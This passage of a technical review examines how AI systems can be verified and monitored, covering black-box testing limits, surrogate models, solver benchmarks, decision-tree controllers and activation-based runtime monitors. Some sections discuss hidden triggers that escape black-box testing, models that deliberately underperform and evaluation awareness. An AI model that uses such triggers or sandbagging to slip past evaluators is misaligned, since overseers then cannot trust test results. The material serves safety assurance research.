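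Another argument is that an explanation short enough for a person to grasp has to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while such an explanation might fill a kilobyte, about a billionth as much. If a short explanation did capture everything, developers could probably have built a far smaller model in the first place.

That is a good reason to doubt that anyone will fully explain a large model, but verification may require much less. The proof about the braking car in UMNAI's design needed only the network's minimum output over a stated range. Unusual cases are also a problem for behavioural testing, because a test set with few of them provides little evidence about them.

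Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to interpretability's record. A 2020 study found that one kind of saliency map barely changed when researchers replaced parts of the network with random values. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding neurons involved in one task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, but those neurons explained the behaviour less well when the task's format changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders, which try to break activations down into a few meaningful features, did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. An earlier critique, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, says its author had never seen anyone in industry use GradCam, a popular method for highlighting influential pixels.

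Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, reported that the DeepMind team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer models completely and had turned to work it could test on current models. Nanda cited Anthropic's research on whether a Claude model recognises that it is being evaluated, in which simply adjusting activations worked better than complex methods.

These failures are evidence against detailed explanation, but not against every use of a model's internals. Hendrycks and Hiscott favour representation engineering, in which researchers find and alter patterns of activity across many neurons, so they do not recommend that developers rely on behaviour alone.

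Nanda's essay describes ways to strengthen behavioural methods. Overseers can question several copies of a model separately and look for inconsistencies, or edit the model's written reasoning so that it appears to have concluded it isn't being tested. One commenter suspected that such methods look better in research than they would in practice, because companies train commercial chatbots heavily to seem friendly, which may make their outputs less revealing than those of laboratory models. Another replied that researchers who study how to control untrusted AI systems usually assume such methods fail. They rely instead on evidence that a system is unable to do something, which is harder to fake through pleasant answers.

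### What a finite number of tests can prove

According to Casper and colleagues, no finite number of queries can guarantee how a black-box system will behave "without additional assumptions". Suppose a system passes a million tests, but at least one possible input remains untried. Another system could give the same million answers and fail on the untried input. A tester who sees only the answers cannot tell which of the two systems they are testing.

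Modest assumptions can make a finite number of tests conclusive. A program with 20 yes-or-no inputs has 1,048,576 possible input combinations. If it always gives the same answer to the same combination, engineers can establish its behaviour completely by testing them all. In the braking example, suppose engineers know that force never rises with distance and never falls with closing speed. A single query at 10 metres and 5 metres per second, returning 0.85, then proves that the force is at least 0.85 whenever the obstacle is within 10 metres and the closing speed is at least 5 metres per second. But engineers can't establish that the model has this property from a finite number of queries alone, so they need to design it in or examine the model's formula.

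Testers can also settle for a bound on the failure rate. If a system failed on 0.1% of inputs, its chance of passing 3,000 independent random tests would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. A tester who sees no failures in 3,000 tests can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.1%. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) calculates that finding a fault that affects one input in 1,000 takes 2,996 tests for a 95% chance of success and 4,606 for a 99% chance.

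This method works equally well for a three-rule model and a network with a trillion parameters, because it depends only on the model's answers. However, a failure rate of 0.1% could still mean 1,000 failures a day in a service that makes a million decisions daily. Bounding the rate at one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure.

The tests must also be independent. Three thousand video frames from one drive may amount to only a few tests, because neighbouring frames are so similar. Repeated attempts also weaken the result. If developers submitted 20 versions of a system, each with a true failure rate of 0.1%, and each faced a fresh set of 3,000 tests, there would be about a 64% chance that at least one passed by luck. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) considers that developers may have calibrated a system specifically to pass. For example, they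 could make a hazard detector raise an alarm at everything, so that it never missed a hazard but was useless.

The bound's most important limit is that it applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (2022) separates failures inside a system's intended scope from failures outside it. For a detector of German stop signs, testing on a representative sample of German streets provides evidence only about the intended scope. Suppose the failure rate within that scope is at most 0.1%, but 2% of real inputs fall outside it. The tester has no evidence about those inputs and must allow for failure on all of them, which raises the overall bound to about 2.1%.

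Testers who know how test conditions differ from those in use can adjust for the difference. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes grouping test cases into classes and re-weighting the results by how often each class should occur in use. Suppose a car fails in 0.05% of cases on clear roads and 4% in snow. If snow makes up 1% of the tests, the overall failure rate is about 0.09%. For a driver who meets snow 30% of the time, it is about 1.2%. But 3,000 tests would include only about 30 in snow, and passing all 30 would show only that the failure rate in snow is below about 10%. The method also requires a model of how often each condition occurs. The paper acknowledges that building one in a manageable way seems impossible at first sight.

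Srivastava proves how large the resulting error can be when a failure has a trigger that is rare in testing but common in use. Suppose the trigger appears in one test in 10,000 but in half of real cases. An unsafe model always fails on it, and a safe model never fails. With 1,000 tests, the tester has a 90% chance of never seeing the trigger, in which case the two models give identical results. Yet their failure rates in use are 50% and zero. Srivastava shows that for any method of estimating the failure rate in use, the average error for at least one of the models is at least:

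(δL / 4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ

Here δ is the trigger's share of real cases, ε its share of tests, m the number of tests, and L the difference the trigger makes to the failure rate. In this example, the error is at least 0.5/4 × 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 11 percentage points.

Choosing each query based on earlier answers doesn't necessarily help. If the triggers are scattered at random, any strategy of 1,000 queries has at most a 10% chance of finding one. Srivastava also describes a cryptographic trigger that no feasible number of queries would reveal, although a person with the key could activate it every time. But a tester who could run the model's internal check for the trigger could easily construct a trigger. White-box access might therefore defeat this design if the tester found the check in the weights.

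These are worst-case results, and Srivastava does not claim that typical models contain such triggers. The paper's argument for probes is weaker than its argument against black-box tests. Srivastava proves that a probe of known accuracy can help estimate the failure rate in use, but the proof assumes that the probe's user has samples of real inputs, which the black-box tester lacks. With the same inputs and a way to judge the answers, the black-box tester could estimate the failure rate by counting failures.

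### What a proof about a surrogate is worth

Engineers who cannot verify an opaque system may be able to verify a readable surrogate that imitates it. The result transfers to the system in a limited way. Whenever the system violates its specification, either the surrogate gives the same answer, and so violates it too, or the two disagree. For inputs drawn from one distribution, therefore:

system's violation rate ≤ surrogate's violation rate + disagreement rate

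If the surrogate violates the specification on 0.5% of inputs and disagrees with the system on 2%, the system violates the specification on at most 2.5% of inputs. If a solver proves that the surrogate never violates the specification, the bound falls to 2%.

The disagreement rate usually comes from testing, so the proof is still subject to the limits of finite tests. If the two models agree on 3,000 independent inputs, engineers can conclude with 95% confidence that they disagree on at most 0.1% of inputs. If the surrogate never violates the specification, the system's violation rate is also at most 0.1%. But engineers could get the same bound without a surrogate by checking the system's 3,000 answers for violations. Direct checking may give a tighter bound, because many disagreements do not violate the specification. The surrogate is more useful when violations are hard to recognise, or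 when engineers expect to add specifications later, because one measured disagreement rate applies to every property they prove about the surrogate.

The bound weakens as runs get longer. Suppose the two models disagree on 0.1% of the decisions in a typical run, and the surrogate provably completes every run safely. Over 100 steps, the chance that they disagree at least once is at most 10%, so the system violates the specification in at most 10% of runs. Over 1,000 steps, the bound reaches 100% and is uninformative. After the first disagreement, the system may enter situations that the surrogate would have avoided, so the surrogate's safe run no longer shows what will happen. A disagreement rate measured on isolated examples may not apply to these runs. For example, a test set of cars in the middle of their lane provides little evidence about a car that has begun to drift.

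An average disagreement rate also does not limit the harm in the worst case. All the disagreements may be dangerous, and an attacker who finds one can use it repeatedly. Engineers would need a limit on disagreement that holds for every input. If they proved that the system's brake force was always within 0.05 of the surrogate's, and that the surrogate's was always at least 0.85, they would know that the system's was always at least 0.8. But proving the 0.05 limit requires analysing the opaque system itself.

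If the readable model makes the decisions, there is no second model to disagree with it, and a proof about its formula is a proof about those decisions. This is the strongest formal argument for Rudin's position and for the version of UMNAI's design in which the explainable network controls the car. It doesn't show that the readable model would drive as well as the opaque one it replaced.

### When activations add nothing to the transcript

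Denamganaï proves that, for some questions, a language model's activations can reveal nothing beyond what the visible text reveals. The paper studies natural language autoencoders, in which one model writes an English explanation of one of a language model's activations and a second model tries to reconstruct the activation from that explanation.

The result, Proposition 3.7, covers questions that the transcript settles, such as whether the user asked about trademarks. A language model computes its activations from its weights and the transcript so far. If the weights do not depend on the conversation, the activations can carry information about the answer only through the transcript. The explanation, in turn, can carry it only through the activation it describes. Processing data can lose information about a question but cannot create any, a principle called the data-processing inequality.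 Therefore:

information in the explanation ≤ information in the activation ≤ information in the transcript

Suppose half of a set of conversations mention trademarks. Whether a particular conversation does is one bit of information, and the transcript contains the whole bit. If an activation contains 0.6 bits of it, an explanation of that activation can contain at most 0.6. A monitor with the transcript already has the full answer, so neither the activation nor its explanation can add to it.

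This limit does not apply to questions about the model's own processing, because the transcript does not determine their answers. For example, given a multiple-choice question and a hint that the answer is B, one model may work out the answer and choose B, while another chooses B because of the hint. The two models can produce identical transcripts with different activations, because their weights differ. In Denamganaï's experiments, a simple probe detected whether a hint had caused the answer.

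The extra information in activations is about the weights. A monitor that knew the weights and had enough computing power could recompute every activation from the transcript, so reading the activations would again add nothing. An auditor who can query the model may not need the activations either. Denamganaï established the correct answers in the hint experiment by running the model again without the hint, which requires only black-box access. Activations have a clearer advantage when the auditor cannot repeat the run, or when repeating it would not help. For example, a model that deliberately underperforms might do so every time.

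Proposition 3.7 also limits what information the activations contain, not what a monitor can extract from them. The number 8,051 fully determines its prime factors, 83 and 97, but most people would need time to find them. Similarly, a long transcript may contain enough information to answer a question, but not in a form that lets a monitor work out the answer in time, while the model's activations contain the answer in a form that a probe can read quickly.

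A readable explanation of a model's internals can be false. In a natural language autoencoder, one model describes an activation in text and a second reconstructs the activation from that text. Developers score the pair by how accurate the reconstruction is. Suppose the first model swapped the words "copyright" and "trademark" in its explanations, and the second reversed the swap. The score would stay the same, but a person reading the explanation would be misled. Denamganaï proves that the score stays the same under any consistent relabelling that the second model reverses, so it cannot guarantee that a person will understand the explanation correctly.

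### Wrong specifications

A proof of safety is only as good as its specification and its model of the environment. Rueß and Burton call the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they specify a "semantic gap". It can arise because the environment is too unpredictable to describe in full, because the system is too complex, or because the system takes over decisions that used to depend on human intuition or ethical judgement. Safety certification traditionally requires a correct and complete specification before a system is used, which they consider unrealistic for AI systems in open environments.

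Rueß and Burton give the example of an emergency braking system. Engineers define a set of safe states and prove that braking from any of them leads to another safe state. The proof depends on how they define that set and how they expect the car to move. If they assume that the brakes slow the car by 8 metres per second every second, they can prove that a car travelling at 10 metres per second stops in 6.25 metres and avoids a stationary pedestrian 10 metres away. On ice, the brakes might slow it by only 2 metres per second every second. The car would then need 25 metres to stop and would hit the pedestrian, even though the proof's logic is valid.

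A system can also satisfy a specification in ways its writers did not want. For example, a car that never moves meets a requirement that it never run into a pedestrian. A readable model makes it easier to notice that its rules always stop the car, but a solver will report that the requirement is met unless someone has also required the car to make progress.

Behavioural tests depend on specifications too. The 0.1% bound from 3,000 tests without a failure covers only what the testers counted as a failure. If they checked whether the car hit anything but not whether it braked too hard for the driver behind to stop, the bound does not cover rear-end collisions caused by such braking.

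A runtime monitor can check some of these assumptions while the system is in use. It could measure how quickly the car slows and warn the driver when the rate falls below 8 metres per second squared. But engineers can build that check only if they have recognised that their proof depends on the road's grip.

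## Verification studies on controllers and small networks

### Checking a network and checking a tree

Most networks in verification studies consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive (the unit is "on"), or 0 if it is not ("off"). Once a solver fixes each unit as on or off, the network reduces to a linear formula that is easy to check. But each unit has two settings, so a network with n units has up to 2ⁿ combinations, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units.

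*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check, but finding one can be as hard as solving any of a large family of logical puzzles, for which nobody knows a method that is always fast. Turning a puzzle into a network shows why. Suppose the puzzle asks for true or false values of A, B and C that satisfy a list of clauses, one of which is "A or B or not C". The network receives A, B and C as numbers from 0 to 1, where 1 means true. One unit computes max(0, C − A − B), which is 1 if the clause fails and 0 for every other combination of 0s and 1s. Two more units compute max(0, A) − max(0, 2A − 1), which is zero only if A is exactly 0 or 1, and B and C each have a similar pair. The puzzle has a solution if some input makes all these results zero, so a solver that was fast on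 every network would also be fast on every such puzzle.

A single decision tree is much easier to check. Each leaf covers a box of inputs, with a lower and an upper limit for each input. To check that a car always brakes when an obstacle is within 10 metres, a program looks at the leaves one by one. If a leaf's box overlaps that range and its action is not braking, any point in the overlap is a counterexample. If the program finds no counterexample in any leaf, it has proved the property. The work grows only in proportion to the number of leaves and inputs.

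This speed depends on already having the function as a tree of manageable size. In the 2025 workshop paper *Towards a Partial Coverage of Neural Network Explanations Using Approximation Networks*, Brassart and Simon timed the conversion of small networks into binary decision diagrams, which are tree-like branching structures. The networks had yes-or-no inputs and a single hidden layer of ten units. Conversion took 0.018 seconds with five inputs, 3.5 seconds with 15 and 2,693 seconds with 25. A readable form makes later checks fast, but producing it can be as hard as verifying the network.

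### What grows over time

Checking each leaf of a decision tree once can prove a property of a single decision, but a controller makes many decisions, and each changes the situation in which it makes the next. Suppose a car is between 28 and 32 metres from an obstacle, and its tree applies the brakes at 30 metres or less. The verifier has to split this range in two, because the car brakes in only one part of it. At the next step, either part may straddle another threshold and have to be split again. A tree with L leaves allows up to Lᵀ sequences of actions in T steps, so even a tree with two leaves allows up to 1,024 sequences in ten steps and about 10⁶⁰ in 200.

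Adding a state machine multiplies the pieces further. Two cars at the same distance and speed may act differently if one is in Warn and the other in Brake, so the verifier has to track the two cases separately.

*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) reduces this growth by discarding any piece that lies inside another with the same action, which does not affect the result. It still has to approximate how the pieces move. After a second of driving, the faster cars are closer to the obstacle, but the smallest box around all the cars also includes fast cars that have barely moved, which do not exist. Because the verifier checks these impossible cases along with the real ones, a proof of safety is reliable, but a verdict of "unsafe" may be a false alarm. Slanted shapes called zonotopes can follow linear motion exactly, but the tree's thresholds then cut them into pieces that the verifier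 can only approximate.

Schilling, Lukina and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time*, proved that no algorithm can determine in every case whether a system controlled by a decision tree is safe if it runs without a time limit, even when its motion is very simple. For a fixed number of steps, the problem is PSPACE-complete, so it is at least as hard as verifying a single decision by a ReLU network. A single decision is easier to verify for a tree than for a network, but this advantage may therefore disappear when the tree controls a moving system.

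### Aircraft networks and the solver competition

Reluplex was an early demonstration that solvers could verify networks of practical interest. Earlier specialised tools had handled networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to verify prototypes for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. The system used 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs, five inputs describing the two aircraft, and an output for each of five possible instructions.

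Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving linear constraints. It lets some units temporarily break the ReLU rule, then repairs them one at a time. It considers a unit's "on" and "off" cases separately only when repairs are not enough, and many units never need this. Katz and colleagues used it to prove that the networks always report no conflict when the other aircraft is far enough away, and never report this when the aircraft is close and on a collision course. They compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers but not with black-box testing.

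The original ACAS Xu checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 neural network verification competition, Ladner and colleagues allowed 116 seconds for each of 186 checks on the same networks. Three tools completed all of them, and the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, usually needed less than three seconds. It uses a graphics processor to calculate upper and lower bounds on each unit's output, layer by layer. If a unit's bounds show that it is always on in the stated input range, the tool can skip the "off" case. If the bounds are too loose to decide the check, the tool splits the problem and calculates tighter bounds for each part.

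The competition's main track had 3,373 problems on 467 networks, with an average time limit of about 141 seconds. α,β-CROWN solved 94% of them, producing 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results on six of the problem sets show how much the difficulty varied:

| Problem set | Parameters per network | Average time limit | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
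| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Image classification (VGG-16) | 138 million | 20 minutes | 18 of 18 |
| Image classification (Tiny ImageNet) | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 177 of 200 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 8 minutes | 36 of 45 |
| Image classification (vision transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The largest network caused no failures, but the winner failed on 77 problems involving transformers with less than a thousandth as many parameters. The type of unit and the range of inputs matter too. Some of the VGG-16 problems change a single pixel, whereas the transformer problems change every pixel slightly, and their designers removed those that a basic method could solve. ReluSplitter, one of the competition's problem generators, rewrites a network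 so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify. A model's form can therefore affect how hard it is to verify even when its behaviour stays the same, which supports part of UMNAI's case for readable structures.

Developers can also train opaque networks to be easier to verify, but this reduces accuracy, just as using a readable model may reduce performance. In one competition set, a network trained this way classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and the solver could prove that 66.0% of the images would keep the correct label if each colour value changed by up to 2/255. For changes of up to 8/255, a network of the same design classified 57.2% correctly, and the solver could prove that 35.5% would keep the correct label. Ordinary networks exceed 90% accuracy on the same images.

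The competition included a black-box baseline, SobolBox, which samples a network's inputs and then searches for violations near the most extreme outputs. It found 42 of the 47 violations in the ACAS Xu problems, four more than SuperSimple, a basic tool that searches using the network's gradients. On sentence classification, where the networks have 30 inputs instead of five, SobolBox found 203 of 662 violations and SuperSimple found them all. The two tools ran on the same type of machine but differ in other ways, so this is only suggestive evidence that internal access helps more as the number of inputs grows. SobolBox also reported that the property held in 115 ACAS Xu problems because it found no violations, but this does not prove that none exist.

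Solvers also make errors. The organisers penalised fourth-placed NeuralSAT 94 times for wrong answers or missing counterexamples, and α,β-CROWN once. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, far more than any rival. But that set contains almost no known violations, so the competition had little chance of catching a false proof. The organisers hope to eventually require solvers to produce proofs that other programs can check.

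### Controllers rewritten as trees

Researchers can replace the network instead of improving the solver. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, which trains a decision tree to imitate a network's policy, the rule the network uses to choose actions.

VIPER works in rounds. It runs the current policy, starting with the network, and records the situations that arise. It labels each situation with the action the network would choose, adds it to a dataset, and fits a new tree. Later rounds run the tree, so the data include situations that result from the tree's mistakes. After the last round, VIPER keeps the tree that performs best.

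VIPER also gives more weight to situations where a mistake could lose more reward. The weight is the expected reward from following the network minus the expected reward after the worst possible action. For example, a situation where those rewards are 20 and 0 has a weight of 20, so it is twenty times as likely to appear in the tree's training data as one where they are 20 and 19, which has a weight of 1. For the video game Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes that achieved a perfect score, while an earlier method without these weights needed 7,967 nodes.

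Bastani and colleagues then measured how far each of five Pong situations could change before the tree chose a different action. This took just under 2.9 seconds per situation. For a neural network, Reluplex took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds on four of the situations and had not finished the fifth after an hour. The tree's answers were also more precise. This directly compares a readable controller with an opaque one, but the network was not the one that VIPER had imitated. Solvers have also become much faster since, so the tree's advantage would probably be smaller today.

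VIPER's tree for a simpler version of Pong had 31 nodes and played perfectly in trials. Trials could not establish that it would never miss the ball, however long the game lasted, so Bastani and colleagues set out to prove it. They proved that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, after which the same argument applies again.

The solver found a counterexample in which the ball started near the edge and the paddle missed it after moving back and forth. The original network did not make this mistake, so the imitation had introduced the fault, even though the tree had a perfect test score. The researchers examined the case, found a poor decision in the tree, and added a node at the top to override it. The solver then proved that the repaired tree never loses. Making the paddle slightly longer also solved the problem. Each check took less than five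 seconds.

In cart-pole, another standard task, a controller moves a cart to keep a pole upright. A tree with one question and two leaves earned the maximum reward, and a solver took 1.5 seconds to prove that the pole would stay up. The proof covered only the first ten steps and used a linear approximation of the physics.

The trees lost little or no reward in these experiments. For half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, the tree scored 4,014 against the network's 4,189, a loss of about 4%. But it had 9,757 nodes, and Bastani and colleagues did not verify it. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that people can trace any single decision in such a tree but cannot work through a deep one themselves. Some of the nodes may be unnecessary, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER's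 trees do not achieve the best balance between size and performance.

Anna Lukina, a computer scientist at Delft University of Technology, has studied trees as controllers and as a way to expose faults in opaque controllers. In *Combining Runtime Monitoring and Machine Learning with Human Feedback* (2023), she observes that most research on learning trees, including her own, has aimed at accuracy rather than formal safety.

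VESPA trains the tree directly for safety. When the verifier finds a possible violation, called a counterexample, VESPA traces the car or cart back to an earlier position. Half of the next training runs start from such positions. On cart-pole, this raised the average number of steps proved safe from 63.8 to at least 92.7, compared with ten in VIPER's proof. Two rounds of this training achieved as much as ten rounds without counterexamples.

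High reward was again weak evidence of safety. None of the cart-pole trees with nearly maximal reward passed verification for the full 200 steps, and one passed for only 27. Some of these failures may be false alarms, since the verifier overestimates where the cart can go. The verifier also ran out of memory on some trees, so the average of 92.7 steps is a lower bound.

König and colleagues had more success with a car that must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. In 53 of 60 runs, they turned a decision tree that failed verification into one that provably reached the goal within 200 steps from every permitted starting position. Earlier proofs, including one by Schilling, Lukina and colleagues, covered only 15–30% of those positions. The 60 runs are not fully independent, because they include the same trained trees with and without redundant branches. The car also has only two state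 variables, position and velocity, far fewer than a walking robot has.

Verification of neural controllers has progressed on similar tasks. In 2018, the only way Bastani and colleagues knew to prove that a network kept a system stable was to check a fine grid of states. On cart-pole, a similar search ran for over ten minutes and verified a region 10⁻¹⁵ times the volume of the one they verified for a decision tree in 3.9 seconds. In the 2026 competition, two tools settled all 80 stability problems for a neural controller flying a simulated quadrotor, with an average time limit of about 27 seconds per problem. The problems used a small network to approximate the quadrotor's physics, so the proofs hold for that approximation.

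### Verifying only some decisions

If no readable model is accurate enough for every case, developers can use one for the easier cases and leave the rest to a larger network. Brassart and Simon combine a large network with several small ones, each simple enough to convert into a decision diagram. The system outputs yes if any of these networks does. Engineers can verify the small networks, and the system can flag a yes for human review when it comes only from the large one.

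On a diabetes dataset, three small networks accounted for 89% of the system's positive answers, and on some other datasets the figure exceeded 94%. The system's accuracy on the diabetes data was 73%. However, the small networks wrongly classified 27% of the negative cases as positive, and the large network could not reverse those errors. The guarantee also covers only part of the system. If a small network's output provably does not depend on gender, two people who differ only in gender will get the same output from it. But when that output is negative, the large network may still classify them differently.

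Some authors use "verification" for much weaker checks. Soundrarajan, Fiandrino and colleagues (2025), in *On AI Verification in Open RAN*, pair an opaque controller for mobile networks with tree-based verifiers that infer from traffic data which type of service each user is receiving. The verifiers were 82% accurate for one version of the controller and 91% for another. They may help operators notice odd behaviour, but they don't prove anything about the controller.

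### Models that stand in for perception

The tree studies assume that a controller receives the exact position of everything. A system with a camera has to estimate these positions, and engineers cannot easily specify the set of all pictures in which, say, an aircraft is two metres left of a line. One solution is to replace the camera and its network with an explicit model of their errors.

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu et al., 2023) analyses TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that helps an aircraft follow the centre line of a taxiway. TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading from images. The researchers divided each quantity into a few categories and used 11,108 test samples to count how often the network confused one category with another. For example, when the aircraft was left of the line, the network might output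 "left" 90% of the time, "centre" 8% and "right" 2%. The researchers combined these probabilities with the rules for steering and motion to form a Markov chain, from which a program can calculate the chance that the aircraft ends up in an error state.

This design pairs an explicit behavioural model with an opaque network and needs only black-box access to that network. A behavioural model can therefore support formal analysis without a readable model inside it. The result is a probability rather than a guarantee for every picture, and it depends on how well the test samples represent real conditions.

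A single table of errors can also hide clusters of mistakes. Suppose the network is wrong 2% of the time in bright light and 20% in the dark, and half of all journeys take place in each, so the average error rate is 11%. If the light varied at random from step to step, the chance of three errors in a row would be 0.11³, or about 0.13%. But the light usually stays the same throughout a journey, so the true chance is the average of 0.02³ and 0.2³, about 0.4%, which is three times as high. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) addresses this by building separate error models for bright and dark conditions and analysing TaxiNet over 20 steps in each. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) adds a stage in which engineers check whether a guarantee calculated from sample runs still holds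 where they intend to use the system.

Engineers can instead replace the camera with a network that generates pictures. One set of competition problems joins such a generator to a taxiing controller, forming a single network with 203,000 parameters. Its four inputs are the aircraft's position and heading and two numbers that vary the surroundings. The solver must determine whether the controller's output always stays within a set margin of a simpler model's output. The simpler model has a linear formula for each region of inputs, much like UMNAI's explainable network.

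Eight solvers settled all 60 problems, proving 59 and finding a counterexample to one. SobolBox reached the same totals but gave no proofs. Because the margin holds for every input in the range, engineers could use the simpler model in further proofs about the aircraft. But the margin covers only pictures the generator can produce, which may not include a wet taxiway or a dirty lens.

### Automata learned from recurrent networks

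A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries information forward in its internal state, so it resembles a state machine with unnamed states. Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2021) compared three ways to check such networks in *Property-Directed Verification and Robustness Certification of Recurrent Neural Networks*.

The black-box baseline fed random sequences to the network and looked for violations of the specification. Another method trained a finite automaton to imitate the network, where an automaton is a state machine that accepts or rejects sequences, and then verified the automaton. The researchers' method alternated between learning and verification. Whenever the automaton violated the specification on a sequence, they tried that sequence on the network. If the network failed too, they had found a real fault. Otherwise, they used the disagreement to correct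 the automaton.

This method found short counterexamples quickly. The automaton's loops also helped the researchers generalise from one failure to a family of failures by repeating part of the sequence. Random tests do not provide this benefit, since a single long failing sequence may give little indication of why it fails.

The method is much better at finding faults than at ruling them out. Only random tests check that the automaton matches the network, so, as with any surrogate, a proof about the automaton may not hold for the network. Like the TaxiNet model, the automaton is built entirely from the network's inputs and outputs.

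### Proofs from an account of the mechanism

Researchers have also tried to shorten proofs by first working out how a network computes its answers. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to find the largest number in a short list. The networks did this mainly by attending to the largest number and copying it to the output.

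Four numbers from 0 to 63 can form 64⁴ possible lists, about 16.8 million. Running a network on all of them establishes its exact accuracy without requiring any understanding of how it works. The researchers instead used their account of the mechanism to derive upper limits on how much attention could go to the smaller numbers and how far this could distort the answer. They could then prove a minimum accuracy with less computation.

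One study compared 102 strategies for proving guarantees about small networks. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees, while more faithful accounts of how a network worked gave stronger ones. The main obstacle was the part of each network that the account did not explain. Small irregularities there usually cancelled out when the network ran, but a short proof had to assume that they all made the result worse.

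Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, applied the approach to networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects. Five objects have 120 rearrangements, which gives 14,400 possible pairs. Their proof took about a third as long as checking every pair, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. Earlier explanations of the same kind of network were too incomplete to yield a useful guarantee. Trying to write a proof therefore tested how well people understood the network, which measuring its performance alone would not have done.

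In both studies, exhaustive black-box testing was feasible and gave the more accurate result. Language models have too many possible inputs to test this way. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 6 × 10¹⁸ four-token prompts, so a proof would have to be far shorter than a list of cases. It would also have to account for many more layers and assume that the irregularities in each could combine in the worst possible way.

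## Experiments with runtime monitors built on explicit models

Many networks are too large for a solver to verify in full, but engineers can still monitor them in use. A monitor needs an explicit description to compare the system with. Researchers have built such descriptions from a network's normal internal values, the physics of a vehicle, records of an agent's past runs, and rules about combinations of concepts.

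### Ranges of internal values

A network trained to recognise ten road signs has to choose one of the ten even when the camera shows it an advertisement, and it may do so with high confidence. *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) reports that networks often assigned images from unfamiliar classes to familiar ones with near-certainty. The researchers therefore monitored the values inside the networks.

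To build the monitor, they run the training images through the trained network and keep those it classifies correctly. For each class, they record the outputs of the neurons in a layer near the end, group similar records into clusters, and store each neuron's lowest and highest value in each cluster. Each cluster's limits form a box, or activation envelope. In use, the monitor raises a warning if the layer's current values lie outside every box for the predicted class.

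In their two-neuron example, training inputs from one class gave values from 0 to 0.04 on the first neuron and from 0.27 to 0.39 on the second. If the network assigns a new input to that class with values of 0.02 and 0.35, the monitor accepts the answer. If the values are 0.4 and 0.48, it raises a warning, because they fall outside that class's ranges. They do fall within the ranges of the example's other class, 0.3 to 0.52 and 0.45 to 0.51, but the network did not predict that class.

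Clustering matters because one large box can enclose a lot of empty space. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) gives an example in which a network correctly assigns four inputs to class 1. Two have low values on both neurons (at most 0.222) and two have high values (at least 0.61). A single box around all four would also cover the space between the pairs, which contains two other inputs that the network wrongly assigned to class 1. With separate boxes for the low and high pairs, the monitor rejects a new input with values of 0.58 and 0.56, which the single box would accept.

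Wu and colleagues measure the empty space by dividing the large box into a grid. In another of their examples, the smaller boxes touch only 7 of 25 cells, or 28%. They also store boxes for inputs that the network misclassified. If the current values lie in both a "correct" box and a "mistaken" one, the monitor returns "uncertain".

Henzinger and colleagues tested their box-based monitor on images of handwritten digits, clothing, everyday objects and traffic signs. They trained each network on some of the classes and used images from the rest as unfamiliar inputs. They plotted the detection and false-alarm rates as bars without giving the figures, but reported that a baseline using thresholds on the network's confidence performed poorly when the network had been trained on only a few classes. Another baseline, which stores neuron patterns as logical formulas, ran out of memory on a layer of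 84 neurons. The box-based monitor needed less than a millisecond per image.

When the researchers also used test images of the familiar classes to build the boxes, the false alarms necessarily disappeared, because the monitor never rejects an input it was built from. The larger boxes still often detected almost as many unfamiliar images as before. In a test with five familiar and five unfamiliar digits, enlarging every box by 9% was enough to eliminate false alarms.

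Wu and colleagues built 480 monitors for a network that reads digits and tested them on 10,000 digits and 10,000 pictures of clothing. The monitors raised few false alarms but missed many of the clothing pictures until the researchers made the boxes smaller. This should have been an easy test because clothing looks so unlike digits. The best layer to monitor varied between datasets, and the researchers knew of no general way to predict it.

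Henzinger and colleagues also combined their boxes, an internal check, with a confidence threshold, an external one. No combination was clearly better than the boxes alone. Their results support monitoring internal values, but they don't show that a monitor needs a readable model, since theirs works without anyone knowing what a neuron's value means.

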